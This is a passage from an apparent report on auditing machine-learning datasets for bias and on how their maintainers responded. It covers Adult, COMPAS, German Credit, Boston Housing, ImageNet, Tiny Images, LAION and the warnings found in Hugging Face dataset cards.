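Auditors have since tried to automate this kind of count, because classifying hundreds of thousands of faces by hand is expensive. Lafargue, Claeys and Loubes (2025), in *Fairness is in the details*, trained a neural network to estimate skin type from a photograph and combined it with existing software for age and gender. They applied the method to 10,000 computer-generated faces and 1,500 pictures from CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 celebrity photographs. Three people also labelled all these pictures by hand to check the software's estimates.

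Lafargue and colleagues discuss an existing measure of imbalance called diversity loss. An auditor calculates it by dividing each group's actual share by its target share and subtracting the smallest result from one. A score of 0 means every group meets its target, and a score near 1 means at least one group is almost absent. With a target of 25% for each of the four groups in *Gender Shades*, IJB-A would score 1 − 4.4/25, or about 0.82, and the parliamentary benchmark would score about 0.15. Lafargue and colleagues object that the measure considers only the worst-represented group. It also does not account for mistakes in the labels.

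Such mistakes can hide a shortage of people from one group. Suppose that 5% of the people in a collection have the darkest skin type, and that the software recognises 80% of them but wrongly puts 5% of everyone else in that category. It will report a share of 8.75%, because most of the people it counts have lighter skin. Lafargue and colleagues therefore adapted standard statistical tests to allow for the software's error rate. They compared each gender's share with one half, and the mix of ages and skin types with estimates for the world's population.

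The choice of target is partly a value judgement. A collection that matches the world's population may still have too few people from a small group to test a product on that group. A statistical test can show that a group is scarcer than intended, but someone still has to decide whether to add pictures, publish a warning or stop using the collection for certain tasks.

### Replacing Adult

Researchers often use Adult, the 1994 US survey data, to test fairness methods, which aim to reduce differences in how a model treats groups. In *Retiring Adult* (2021), Ding, Hardt and colleagues showed that the choice of a $50,000 income threshold can change a study's conclusions.

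Adult records only whether each income is above or below $50,000, so nobody can move the threshold using the dataset alone. Ding and colleagues had to find the original survey, which the documentation called only the "1994 Census database". They matched Adult's columns one by one against more than 400 candidate variables in government records. Their reconstruction had 49,531 rows, compared with 48,842 in Adult, and included each person's actual income.

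In 1994, about 24% of Americans earned more than $50,000, but only 12% of Black Americans and 11% of women did. A model that predicted an income of $50,000 or less for everyone would therefore be right about 76% of the time overall, 88% of the time for Black people and 89% of the time for women. A standard model trained on the Adult dataset was right 85% of the time overall, 91.4% for Black people and 92.7% for women. Much of its accuracy for these two disadvantaged groups came from the rarity of high incomes among them, and it improved on the blanket prediction by less than four points in each group. Someone who saw only the model's accuracy could easily conclude that it worked especially well for them.

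The threshold also affects demographic parity, a common fairness measure that requires a model to give the favourable answer to the same share of each group. The invented example below has 1,000 men, 1,000 women and a model that predicts everyone's income perfectly. The last column gives the smallest loss of accuracy needed to make the shares equal.

| Income threshold | Men above it | Women above it | Gap in favourable answers | Accuracy lost by closing it |
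|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | 600 | 350 | 25 points | 12.5 points |
| $50,000 | 300 | 110 | 19 points | 9.5 points |
| $200,000 | 10 | 2 | 0.8 points | 0.4 points |

At $25,000, closing the gap means giving 250 of the 2,000 people (12.5%) the wrong answer, either by rejecting men who earn enough or by accepting women who don't. At $200,000, it takes only eight wrong answers. The people and their incomes are the same in every row, but at the highest threshold the model looks nearly fair, and closing the gap seems to require little loss of accuracy.

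Ding and colleagues found a similar pattern in the real data when they varied the income threshold from $6,000 to about $70,000. They tested three well-known fairness methods, which respectively adjust the data before training, the training itself and the finished model's decisions. Achieving demographic parity reduced accuracy considerably more at thresholds near $25,000 than at those near $50,000. When they used the second method to enforce demographic parity, the equal-opportunity gap, which concerns only people whose actual incomes are above the threshold, grew steadily as the threshold rose. At high thresholds, so few people had qualifying incomes that the estimates were too uncertain to compare usefully.

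A warning about the threshold would help readers interpret old results, but it would not let researchers test a different threshold. Ding and colleagues recommended new datasets and supplied them, along with software for making more. The data come from the American Community Survey, which people must answer by law and which is much larger than the government survey behind Adult. The five tasks are to predict income, employment, public health insurance, journey time to work and whether someone has moved house. Each task has separate datasets for the 50 states and Puerto Rico in each of five years. The income task keeps the $50,000 threshold so that it can replace Adult, and versions with other thresholds are available. Their paper is titled "Retiring Adult", but it states the more modest hope of "at the very least reducing the overreliance on UCI Adult".

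The new data soon showed how misleading results from a single dataset could be. One method reduced the gap in demographic parity by 10% in some states and by almost nothing in others. Another lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point in some states and by nearly five in others. Tests on Adult alone could not have revealed this variation.

However, better data did not make the models fairer. On the reconstructed 1994 records, a model correctly identified 58.0% of high-earning white people and 46.5% of high-earning Black people, a gap of 11.5 points. On almost 1.6 million records from 2018, the gap was 14.8 points. Ding and colleagues take this as evidence that larger and newer datasets do not necessarily reduce disparities. The comparison is imperfect because $50,000 was no longer such a high income in 2018. About 37% of the people in the 2018 data earned more, and the audit's experiments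 show that the threshold matters. Still, the result shows that replacing Adult gives researchers a better test but does not remove the inequality that the test measures.

### Advice against particular uses

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica investigated the tool for racial bias and published the records it had gathered on defendants in Broward County, Florida. Researchers soon began using these records to test fairness methods unrelated to the investigation.

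Some faults in the data can be repaired. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that when ProPublica prepared records for studying reoffending within two years, it applied a two-year cutoff to people who had not reoffended but failed to apply it to those who had. Suppose 100 people were scored early enough to observe for two years, and 40 of them reoffended. Another 100 were scored later and observed for only one year, during which 25 reoffended. The faulty rule keeps those 25 and drops the other 75, so the dataset has 65 reoffenders among 125 people, a rate of 52% instead of 40%. Applying the same cutoff to everyone fixes the problem.

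Other faults are much harder to repair. Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021), a team that included criminal-justice researchers, pointed out in *It's COMPASlicated* that the records contain arrests, not crimes. Police don't patrol every neighbourhood equally, and they don't arrest everyone who breaks the law. The same problem affects a model's inputs, because a defendant's past arrests also reflect where the police were looking. The race labels are questionable too, since they treat Hispanic as a race instead of an ethnicity and have no category for Pacific Islanders.

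An invented case shows how a model can pass a fairness test on such data and still be unfair. Suppose 40 of 100 Black defendants and 40 of 100 white defendants commit another crime, and the police arrest 32 of the Black reoffenders and 16 of the white ones. A model that predicts arrests perfectly will flag those 48 people. It will appear to catch 100% of reoffenders in both groups, because the dataset counts only those who were arrested, but it actually flags 80% of the Black reoffenders and 40% of the white ones. Nobody can correct the score from the dataset alone, because it doesn't record who reoffended without being arrested.

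Bao and colleagues advised researchers not to use COMPAS, or similar criminal-justice data, as a generic example to show that a fairness method works. They also warned against drawing broad conclusions about criminal justice from such data alone. But they explicitly did not advocate avoiding the data altogether. They encouraged researchers who want to study criminal justice to work with specialists, learn how courts use the scores and describe the limits of their results. For researchers who only need to test an algorithm, they preferred well-designed simulations, in which the researcher knows the true answers. They also wanted datasheets for criminal-justice datasets, so they recommended both warnings and non-use, for different purposes.

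German Credit has a narrower fault. The dataset describes people who received loans from a bank in southern Germany between 1973 and 1975, and whether they repaid on time. One column combines sex with marital status. According to the original documentation, each code in that column referred to one sex, but Fabris and colleagues explain that one code covers women who were married, separated or divorced as well as men who were single. A researcher who reads that code as "female" will count an unknown number of single men as women, and any gap measured between men and women will partly reflect differences in marital status.

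No corrected code list can separate these people, because the dataset holds the same value for all of them. The same documentation also reversed the codes for foreign workers, so that fewer than 5% of the borrowers appeared to be German. That error was easy to fix, and South German Credit, a version of the dataset with the correct code meanings, became available in 2019.

Fabris and colleagues advised readers to treat German Credit results that depend on sex as "noisy at best", but did not ask researchers to discard the dataset entirely. They also advised readers to be sceptical of anyone who claims real-world significance for experiments on Adult, COMPAS or German Credit. They recommended choosing data relevant to the problem, and published short descriptions of more than 200 datasets to help researchers find it.

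Even when they have good advice about a dataset, users can introduce new faults while preparing it. Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, examined 280 uses of 36 tabular datasets in 142 papers. They found that researchers commonly deleted small minority groups or merged them into a category called "other", often for convenience. For 47 of these uses, the papers gave too little information for even an educated guess about which attributes the researchers had treated as protected. None of the datasets recorded religion. Three recorded disability or health, but no paper used that information to test for unfairness. Simson and colleagues recommended that researchers explain their choices and include minority groups responsibly. Changing a dataset or its licence would not be enough to achieve this, because the recommendations concern how researchers use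 the data.

### What decides the recommendation

These auditors' reasoning suggests that the choice of response depends on whether the fault is repairable, how many uses it affects, and whether anything better is available, although they did not follow a common rule for matching faults to responses.

Repair is possible when the missing information still exists somewhere. Dodge and colleagues could undo C4's word filter because the original web pages still existed, and Ding and colleagues could recover the incomes missing from Adult because the government had kept its survey records. No similar source is known for the unrecorded crimes behind COMPAS or the sex of the German borrowers. In those cases, the auditors advised against drawing conclusions that depend on the missing facts.

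Collecting more data fixes only some faults. After *Gender Shades*, IBM retrained its software on a more diverse set of faces and reported a tenfold reduction in errors on darker-skinned women, according to Ding and colleagues. They argue that this worked because a picture of a face usually contains enough information for the right answer, so a model with enough good examples can approach perfect accuracy for everyone. Age, job and education do not determine income as precisely, so some errors will remain however many records a model learns from, and its designers must decide whom those errors affect.

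Whether a warning is enough often depends on how many uses the fault affects. The fault in German Credit ruins a study of sex discrimination but doesn't necessarily affect one that ignores sex. Likewise, the arrest records are needed to investigate how Broward County used COMPAS scores, but not to test a general-purpose algorithm. A specific warning lets safe uses continue, so it is less useful when a fault affects almost every use.

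Auditors can more easily recommend that people stop using a dataset when a substitute exists. Ding and colleagues could propose retiring the Adult dataset because they had built its successor. Buolamwini and Gebru also supplied a new benchmark, but its official portraits were easier to analyse than everyday photographs, so they still wanted an inclusive collection with more varied pictures. Bao and colleagues doubted that a good general benchmark for criminal justice could exist. They suggested using simulations instead, which provide known answers but may leave out what makes real courts difficult to model.

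These considerations do not settle every case. BookCorpus had a copyright problem that affected every use of the books concerned, and a newer replica was available, yet Bandy and Vincent recommended only caution. They described their work as preliminary, which may explain their restraint. The replica also came from the same website and raised similar legal questions. The strength of a recommendation can therefore reflect the auditor's restraint as well as the seriousness of the fault.

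None of these audits recommended a use restriction. COMPAS's faults are much worse for some purposes than for others, which could justify restricting its use, but the records were already public. Bao and colleagues instead suggested that conference organisers and reviewers enforce rules on acceptable use and documentation. This would restrict what researchers could publish without requiring control over the files. COMPAS also includes names or other details that make defendants easy to identify, which is a separate reason to limit access.

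### The case for keeping a flawed dataset

The usual argument for keeping a flawed dataset is comparability. A researcher who improves an existing method needs to run the old and new versions on the same data, or readers can't tell whether the method or the data made the difference. *Beyond Incompatibility* (2022), a paper on conflicts between definitions of fairness, accepts the criticisms of COMPAS but still includes experiments on it, because it extends a method that had been demonstrated on the same records. It presents the results only as a technical comparison and warns that the data had no reliable ground truth, meaning no trustworthy record of who really reoffended.

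This is a reasonable use of a warning, because the authors limited their claim to one that the data might support. Still, if the labels reflect police behaviour, the better-scoring method may only be better at reproducing that behaviour. The comparison shows which method does better on these records but gives little evidence of which would be fairer to defendants.

The need to compare results can also keep a bad benchmark in use indefinitely. Bao and colleagues describe how an influential paper uses a dataset, later papers repeat the experiment, and reviewers come to expect it. An author who leaves the dataset out risks rejection. Some conferences give authors less than a week to respond to reviewers with new experiments, which favours datasets they can download immediately. Each author may have a good reason to use the dataset again, even if the field would benefit from dropping it.

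The argument is stronger for research on the bias itself. Researchers could not have discovered the faulty cutoff in COMPAS without the original files, and Dodge and colleagues needed the deleted pages to measure what C4's filter had done. Fabris and colleagues also see some value in the three popular fairness datasets because the data come from real human decisions and record differences between groups that an invented dataset might not reproduce.

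For ordinary method testing, these benefits rarely justify relying on the flawed dataset alone. If a good substitute exists, as it does for Adult, a researcher can report the old result for continuity and base any general claim on the new data. If no substitute exists, the case for continued use depends on whether the claim would hold despite the known fault. German Credit can still be used to test computing speed, because it doesn't matter who the borrowers were, but it can't support a claim to have reduced discrimination against women.

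## Case histories of warnings, partial removal and withdrawal

An auditor can recommend a response, but the data's distributors have to carry it out. The distributors of four well-known datasets responded very differently. The developers of a software library warned users about Boston Housing and later removed it. ImageNet's maintainers deleted some of its categories, while the makers of Tiny Images withdrew the whole collection. The non-profit LAION advised against using its image data in finished products, but kept distributing it until researchers found illegal pictures in it.

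### Boston Housing

Boston Housing is a table of 506 areas in and around Boston that David Harrison and Daniel Rubinfeld compiled for a 1978 study of how much people would pay for cleaner air. It gives the median value of homes in each area and 13 other facts, such as the crime rate and the average number of rooms. Teachers liked it because it is small and easy to explain. For years it came with scikit-learn, a popular free machine-learning library for Python, and users could load it with one command, `load_boston`.

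One of the 13 columns, called B, is a measure of race that Harrison and Rubinfeld calculated with this formula:

B = 1000 × (Bk − 0.63)²

The Boston Housing dataset's variable B is calculated from the proportion of a town's residents who are Black. It is 396.9 in a town with no Black residents, falls to zero where they make up 63% of the population, and rises again to 136.9 where everyone is Black. Harrison and Rubinfeld assumed that house prices would follow a similar curve, falling at first because white people regarded Black neighbours as undesirable, and rising again in almost entirely Black areas because of discrimination in the housing market. *Revisiting the Boston Housing Dataset*, a guide from Fairlearn, an open-source project that makes tools for assessing fairness, points out that Harrison and Rubinfeld gave no evidence for the curve and no reason for choosing 63%.

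The formula also makes some of the original figures impossible to recover. A town where 50% of residents are Black and a town where 76% are Black both have a B of 16.9. The same ambiguity affects every share from 26% to 100%, except 63%. Smaller shares can be recovered in principle, but M. Carlisle, who investigated the column in 2019, could not match all its values to the original census data.

Harrison and Rubinfeld had a reason to include race. If polluted areas also had more Black residents, a study that ignored race might blame pollution for price differences that discrimination had caused. A model built to predict prices has a different purpose, and its predictions repeat whatever pattern it learns between B and house values. Deleting B does not solve the problem, because other columns can act as proxies for race. Fairlearn's guide warns particularly about the column for the percentage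 of residents whom Harrison and Rubinfeld classed as "lower status".

#### The debate among scikit-learn's developers

In *Replacing the Boston Housing Prices dataset*, a message to scikit-learn's mailing list, Reina (2017) called the dataset's column on race incredibly racist and proposed using data on houses in Ames, Iowa, instead, which had more than five times as many examples. Several people objected. One argued that nobody can rule out race as an influence on prices without measuring it, and another that beginners benefited from the many tutorials based on the Boston data.

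Gaël Varoquaux, a scikit-learn developer at the French research institute Inria, argued that all data about society reveal its inequalities. "Not working on such data is hiding problems, not fixing them," he wrote, and concluded that scikit-learn would keep the Boston data. In *Replacing the Boston Housing Prices dataset*, Nunez-Iglesias (2017) agreed that the data could help teach about discrimination, but pointed out that none of the library's tutorials mentioned the column.

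The question came up again after Carlisle published a critique in June 2019 and a user filed a complaint with scikit-learn in January 2020. By October 2020, volunteers had removed the data from the library's examples and automated tests. Olivier Grisel, one of the maintainers, then asked the mailing list whether to deprecate the loading command (announce that a future version will drop it), hide it from the documentation, or keep it and explain the ethical problem to users. Grisel slightly preferred the last option. Nunez-Iglesias (2020), in *About the Boston housing prices dataset*, leaned the same way but wanted the explanation to appear whenever someone loaded the data, arguing that a note in the documentation was not enough.

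Another maintainer, Adrin Jalali (2020), predicted in *About the Boston housing prices dataset* that most people would leave their code unchanged and "mostly ignore the warning". If the command for loading the dataset stopped working, they would have to change something, and Jalali expected them to use another dataset if the maintainers gave them code to copy and paste. Jalali also expected that some would still fetch the Boston data from OpenML, a public dataset repository, without caring about the ethics.

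Replying to an earlier message in *About the Boston housing prices dataset*, Grisel (2020) wrote that removal would break examples in books and slow-to-update tutorials, and that people used the command "A LOT". Christian (2020) argued that dropping the data from scikit-learn would not make the problem go away, and that the data could help people learn about discrimination. But he also noted an open request for someone to write an example teaching this, which scikit-learn still lacked more than three years after Varoquaux had defended the data as teaching material.

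Jalali's prediction was an experienced maintainer's judgement, and nobody in the discussion offered measurements to test it. An episode from early 2021 gives it some support. The blog post *Naive Bias[tm] and Fairness Tooling* (2021) reports finding the Boston data in the main tutorial for FACET, a tool that Boston Consulting Group promoted as a way to make "more ethical decisions". A few months later the blogger found it in the documentation of CausalNex, a tool from a McKinsey company. The description supplied with the data gave the formula for B and explained that it used the proportion of Black residents. People who worked on fairness had either missed this description or not acted on it.

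The blogger then complained to both teams on GitHub, where they developed their software. FACET's developers replaced their tutorial within a day. CausalNex's developers started replacing theirs and began adding data cards to all their examples. Someone who complains this way, unlike someone who issues a general warning, reaches the people responsible for a particular use and asks them for a particular change. These are only two cases, though, and both teams had a reputation for fairness to protect.

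#### From a warning to an error message

In September 2021 the maintainers released scikit-learn 1.0. The release notes, scikit-learn's *Version 1.0* (2021), announced that the `load_boston` command would be removed in version 1.2. Until then, anyone who used it would see a warning. Its documentation page, scikit-learn's *sklearn.datasets.load_boston*, explains that Harrison and Rubinfeld engineered the variable B on the assumption that racial self-segregation raised house prices. The maintainers "strongly discourage the use of this dataset" except to study or teach ethical issues, and they give code for loading data on California or Ames instead.

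A programmer could easily avoid the warning. The example code on the same page turns warnings off before loading the data, under the comment "You should probably not use this dataset."

The maintainers released version 1.2 on 8 December 2022 (du Boisberranger, 2022, *scikit-learn 1.2 release*). Programs that try to load the Boston data in this version stop with an error. The message, which appears in scikit-learn's *Utilities to load popular datasets and artificial data generators*, repeats the explanation and the code for the alternatives. It also includes a few lines of code that download the data from Carnegie Mellon University, for people who want to study the dataset's ethical problems.

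Removal therefore made users notice the problem without making the data hard to get. Someone with an old tutorial could copy the code for loading the California or the Boston data with about the same effort, or keep an older version of scikit-learn. The maintainers could not withdraw the dataset itself because they had only distributed a copy.

Fairlearn's guide says scikit-learn phased out the data in June 2020, which is too early. Grisel was still asking what to do with the command that October, and it worked until scikit-learn 1.2.

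#### Other copies and later use

Keras, a popular library for building neural networks, still supplies the Boston housing data. Its documentation page, *Boston Housing price regression dataset*, warns of "an ethical problem" and strongly discourages any use except to illustrate such problems. The wording is slightly softer than scikit-learn's, because it says only that the variable B "may appear to assume" that segregation affects prices. In the source code, Keras' developers call the Boston data deprecated and offer 600 rows of California data as an approximate replacement.

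Fairlearn kept the Boston housing dataset as a teaching example and added the teaching material that scikit-learn lacked. Its guide explains the history of the B column, the weaknesses of the other columns, and the difference between studying discrimination and building a model that reproduces it. Loading the data through Fairlearn triggers a warning by default, but users can switch it off. The guide strongly discourages using the data to compare prediction methods.

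The developers of SHAP, a library for explaining models' predictions, marked its copy for removal and directed users to the California data. The developers of srlearn, another library, kept their copy so that people could reproduce old results, but their documentation (*boston housing*) told users not to use it for new benchmarks. The description of a copy on Kaggle, a site for sharing datasets and running competitions, gave the formula for B, and a user complained that no other race appeared in the data. *DCA-Bench* (2024), a test of whether AI agents can find faults in datasets, includes this complaint as one of its cases.

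Researchers disagree about whether to stop using the data. *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* (2024) presents it as a deprecated dataset that remains public for reproducing earlier work and studying social bias. *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark for models that learn from tables, excluded it on ethical grounds. But *The Morgan-Pitman Test of Equality of Variances* (2025) uses it to compare neural networks and mentions the debate about B in a footnote. In October 2026 it was still among the 80 regression datasets in *INCONVENIENT* (2026), a benchmark for language models. *LAIR-Net* (2026), from the same month, keeps it because it is part of a fixed set of tests, but cautions that it is "a legacy dataset".

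These examples show that some researchers still used Boston Housing almost four years after scikit-learn removed it, but not how many stopped. Nobody appears to have published a count of its use before and after the warning or the removal. A count based only on searches for `load_boston` would miss anyone who replaced that command with the download code from the error message and kept using the same data. The count would also have to separate lessons about racism in data from ordinary prediction exercises, because the maintainers had approved of the lessons.

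### ImageNet

ImageNet's maintainers tried to remove the worst categories while keeping the rest of the dataset. The full dataset has more than 14 million pictures, sorted into categories from WordNet, a database of English words from the 1980s. In *Excavating AI*, published in September 2019, the researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen criticised ImageNet's categories for people, which included "kleptomaniac", "loser" and "bad person". They objected that using such labels meant judging strangers by their appearance. They also created ImageNet Roulette, a website where visitors could upload a photograph and see how a model trained on these categories labelled it.

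ImageNet's maintainers had been reviewing the same categories. Kaiyu Yang and colleagues judged 1,593 of the 2,832 categories for people to be potentially offensive, and also asked whether the other 1,239 described anything visible in a photograph. A photograph can show that someone is riding a horse but not that they are an only child, so a model trained on the second kind of label can learn to guess from stereotypes even when the label is inoffensive. Luccioni and colleagues report that only 158 of the remaining categories passed this test. About 94% of the original categories were therefore either potentially offensive or hard to judge from a picture.

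It is hard to tell how much Crawford and Paglen influenced the decision to remove more than 600,000 images. Luccioni and colleagues list Crawford and Paglen's critique as the external criticism and the deletions as the action taken, but Crawford co-wrote that paper. When the maintainers announced their findings in September 2019, they said their project had been under way for a year. It therefore began before the essay appeared, although the publicity may have made them act sooner or remove more.

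The deletions also had little direct effect on the version of ImageNet that most researchers use, and mattered mainly to people who used the full collection. The smaller version, ImageNet-1K, was behind the 243 models that Jewitt and colleagues traced. Only three of its 1,000 categories are kinds of people: scuba divers, bridegrooms and baseball players. Developers who trained models on it before and after 2019 would have used the same labels.

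Some researchers already had copies of ImageNet when the deletion of 1,593 offensive categories was announced. A year later, in October 2020, *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* introduced the Vision Transformer, an influential design for image models. Researchers at Google trained some versions on a form of ImageNet with 14 million images and about 21,000 categories. The full collection originally had 21,841 categories, and the deletion would have left about 20,200, so the researchers had probably used the older files. They tested the models mostly on ordinary objects and scenes, and their results do not show whether the offensive labels did any harm.

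According to Luccioni and colleagues, ImageNet's maintainers gave researchers no clear public instruction to stop using the old version. They also note that Tencent ML-Images, a dataset based partly on ImageNet, remained active without a systematic review. Corrections to a source dataset don't carry over to such datasets unless their own maintainers make the same corrections. In 2021, ImageNet's maintainers also blurred the faces of people who appear incidentally in pictures of other things, to protect their privacy.

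### Tiny Images

Tiny Images had similar categories, because its makers had also taken their nouns from WordNet. Antonio Torralba, Rob Fergus and Bill Freeman built it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) by having software enter the nouns into search engines and save the results. This produced about 80 million pictures, each only 32 by 32 pixels. In their 2020 audit, Prabhu and Birhane found thousands of pictures labelled with racist and misogynistic insults, according to SFI's *Lero researcher finds racist and misogynistic terms in image library* (2020), a press release from the Irish research centre where Birhane worked. They also objected that the people in the pictures, including children, had not consented.

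In *Automating Ambiguity*, Birhane writes that the auditors wanted the makers of Tiny Images to follow ImageNet's example and remove the offensive categories. The makers instead withdrew the whole dataset within days of the audit's appearance in June 2020. "It has been taken offline and it will not be put back online," they wrote in a public letter. They apologised and blamed the automated method of collection.

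The makers ruled out a repair because the pictures were too small to check reliably. Software could have deleted every picture filed under a known slur, but not the demeaning pictures filed under ordinary nouns. One person checking a picture every second for eight hours a day would have needed more than seven years to get through all 80 million. Hiring many people would have shortened the work, but the blurred pictures would have been just as hard to judge.

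Birhane recognises in *Automating Ambiguity* that withdrawal raises questions of its own, partly because withdrawn datasets often remain in use. Birhane also argues that large image datasets should be open and accessible, so that researchers can be held to account. Prabhu and Birhane could examine Tiny Images because its makers had published it. A company with a similar private collection would have avoided the audit and the embarrassment. If openness usually leads to withdrawal, some maintainers may decide not to publish their data.

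In a public letter, the makers of Tiny Images asked people to stop using the dataset and delete their copies. None of the other five withdrawn or reduced datasets that Luccioni and colleagues examined came with such a request. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) shows that Papers With Code also marked Tiny Images as deprecated, which put the notice in front of researchers who might never have visited the original website.

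Even so, Luccioni and colleagues found in 2022 that people still circulated, used and cited Tiny Images. They do not give a separate count for it, and a citation can come from someone discussing the withdrawal. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) reports that a GitHub search for the names of Tiny Images and other withdrawn datasets found no machine-learning systems that used them. A later Google search found some projects that GitHub's search had missed, so a low count of software that uses a dataset may only mean that the search was poor.

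According to Luccioni and colleagues, nobody systematically reviewed CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the two derivatives that stayed in use, after Tiny Images was withdrawn. Their continued use does not necessarily mean that the original harm continued, because the researchers who drew them from Tiny Images in 2009 chose new, ordinary labels and paid students to check the pictures. Neither dataset has the insulting labels that prompted the withdrawal. CIFAR-10 has ten categories, such as aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and none for people. CIFAR-100 has five for people (babies, boys, girls, men and women), with 600 pictures in each. Reviewers of CIFAR-100 could concentrate on those 3,000 pictures, checking whom they show and whether any are demeaning. They would also have to consider consent, because relabelling a picture does not obtain the consent of the person in it.

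### LAION's image collections

Unlike the other three groups of maintainers, LAION discouraged some uses of its data from the start. The organisation collects links to pictures on the web and the text that accompanied them. It released LAION-400M, with about 400 million pairs, in 2021 and LAION-5B, with more than five billion, in 2022. Developers use these pairs to train models that connect words with pictures, including models that generate images from written descriptions.

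*Multimodal datasets* (2021), by Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, is an audit of LAION-400M carried out within a few months of the dataset's release. It reports pornography, pictures of rape, and racist and sexist stereotypes. Searches for ordinary words describing women or ethnic groups could return sexual images. A model trained on such pairs of images and text could learn to treat a nationality as a sexual category, even if nobody had written a deliberately insulting label.

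When LAION released the larger collection in March 2022, it described the data as uncurated and recommended it for research. It advised against using the collection "for creating ready-to-go industrial products" because research into the safety of models trained on such data was still in progress. LAION published its list of links and captions under a licence that allowed commercial use, so a company could disregard this advice without breaking the licence.

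Companies did use the data commercially. Stability AI helped fund the development of LAION-5B and in August 2022 released Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on part of the dataset. It then sold access to the model through its website. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed* describes LAION-5B as the training data for the most popular image generators then on the market. As a funder of the dataset, Stability AI probably knew of the advice against commercial use, but it had an obvious commercial reason to go ahead, and no comparable dataset was freely available.

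In May 2022, Google researchers described Imagen, an image generator trained partly on LAION-400M. They cited the audit by Birhane and colleagues and acknowledged that the dataset contained pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes. One reason they gave for not releasing Imagen to the public without further safeguards was the risk that it had learned such stereotypes. This is unusually direct evidence that an audit influenced a later decision, although that decision was about whether to release the model, not which data to use. Google may have had other reasons for caution, such as protecting its reputation.

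Another audit suggested that collecting more data had not diluted the problem. In *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps* (June 2023), Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues compared LAION-400M with a portion of LAION-5B containing about two billion English pairs. Using software to detect hateful language in the captions, they found a rate nearly 12% higher in the larger collection. They also used photographs of faces to test models trained on each collection. The model trained on more data was about twice as likely to associate Black women's faces with the word "criminal", and about five times as likely to do so for Black men's. The detection software makes mistakes, and the face test covered only a few models, but the results gave LAION's users a specific reason for concern.

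LAION kept LAION-5B and LAION-400M available after these audits. It withdrew both in December 2023, when researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B, 1,008 of which outside organisations had confirmed. LAION told 404 Media that it was acting out of "an abundance of caution" and wanted "to ensure they are safe before republishing them". According to 404 Media, messages on LAION's public chat server showed that its leaders had known since 2021 that such material might be in their data.

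LAION withdrew its data because of illegal content, so the case is useful here only as a comparison. It had kept the data available for more than two years after the first bias audit, but withdrew it as soon as the Stanford findings became public. The law probably explains much of the difference. Possessing child abuse images is a serious crime in many countries, and the Stanford researchers warned that anyone who had downloaded the pictures would have thousands of illegal ones. Racist captions rarely create a similar legal risk for a dataset's distributor or users.

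LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online* (2024) reports that LAION worked with child-protection organisations and the Stanford researchers to remove 2,236 links that matched lists of known abuse material, including the 1,008 confirmed ones. LAION considered this figure an upper bound on the number of links that still led to such pictures, because many had probably stopped working. The deletions affected fewer than one link in two million. They were important for the victims and for anyone downloading the data, but removing links to known abuse material could not correct the stereotypes that Birhane and colleagues had found or change models already trained, such as Stable Diffusion.

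### Attributing changes to the response

Records like these are good evidence of who made a decision, what reasons that person gave and which copies remained. They can sometimes also support a claim about cause. FACET's developers replaced an online tutorial within a day of receiving a complaint about it, and the makers of Tiny Images cited the audit in their letter. In both cases, the short delay and the stated reason make any other explanation unlikely.

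The effect on thousands of downstream users is much harder to work out, because nobody knows what they would have done without the response. Use of Boston Housing might have fallen anyway as teachers moved to larger datasets or read Carlisle's critique. Scikit-learn's maintainers also didn't test Jalali's prediction about warnings. They warned users that the command would soon stop working, so anyone who switched may have done so because of the ethical problem or simply to keep a program running.

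A comparison with Keras could help, because its developers warned users but continued to supply the data. Suppose that new scikit-learn tutorials using Boston Housing fell from 100 a year to 40 after version 1.2, while new Keras tutorials using it fell from 100 to 70. The difference between the two declines, 30 tutorials a year, would be an estimate of what removal achieved beyond a warning. This estimate would be reasonable only if Keras's warning had been in place throughout and the two groups of tutorial writers would otherwise have changed their habits at the same rate.

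These four datasets are well documented because they were popular and their critics attracted attention. Maintainers who quietly correct an obscure dataset, or ignore a complaint that nobody else noticed, leave little record. An auditor therefore can't use the share of famous cases that ended in removal to estimate how likely an ordinary maintainer is to respond.

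## How often dataset documentation contains a usable warning

Better evidence about ordinary maintainers comes from researchers who have read dataset documentation in bulk, sometimes thousands of pages at a time. They can check whether anyone wrote a warning and whether it was still with the data when other people downloaded it. These are the first two steps toward a warning changing someone's decision.

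### Vague and usable warnings

A usable warning names the affected group, gives the size of the problem and identifies a use to avoid. Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, quote sentences from real dataset cards that fall short of this. One card mentions that the data might contain the social biases of its time about race, sex and gender. This is true of almost any old text, and it gives readers nothing to check. A card for a collection of recordings is more helpful because it names a group and gives a number: "percentage of female speakers is mostly lower than 50% across languages". But "lower than 50%" could mean 49%, which would hardly matter, or 5%, which could ruin a product.

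An invented warning for a speech dataset might read: "Women speak in 12% of the recordings. A model trained on them got 9% of men's words wrong and 17% of women's. Do not use this dataset alone to build software that transcribes emergency calls." A developer building such software would know to look for more recordings of women.

Writers can't always supply all three parts. Someone who has counted the speakers may not have trained a model, and so can only say that the effect on accuracy is unknown. A list of uses to avoid can mislead people into thinking every other use is safe. The group and the size of the problem are therefore worth stating even when the writer has a particular misuse in mind, because readers can apply them to uses the writer never considered.

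None of the bulk studies scored documents on all three parts. Most recorded only whether a section or topic was present, so their figures are better read as a rough upper limit on the number of usable warnings.

### Dataset cards on Hugging Face

Yang and colleagues collected all 24,065 datasets on Hugging Face on 16 March 2023. Of these, 14,011 had a dataset card file, but 6,578 of the files were empty, so 7,433 datasets (30.9%) had a card with any text.

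Hugging Face's suggested card has five sections: a description of the dataset, its structure, how the makers created it, considerations for using the data, and additional information such as the licence. A warning fits most naturally under considerations, which has separate headings for social impact, biases and other limitations. The researchers used software to find each section's title and check for text beneath it. About 46% of the 7,433 cards had a description and 58% had additional information, but only 8% had anything under considerations. That is roughly 600 cards, or 2.5% of all the datasets on the platform.

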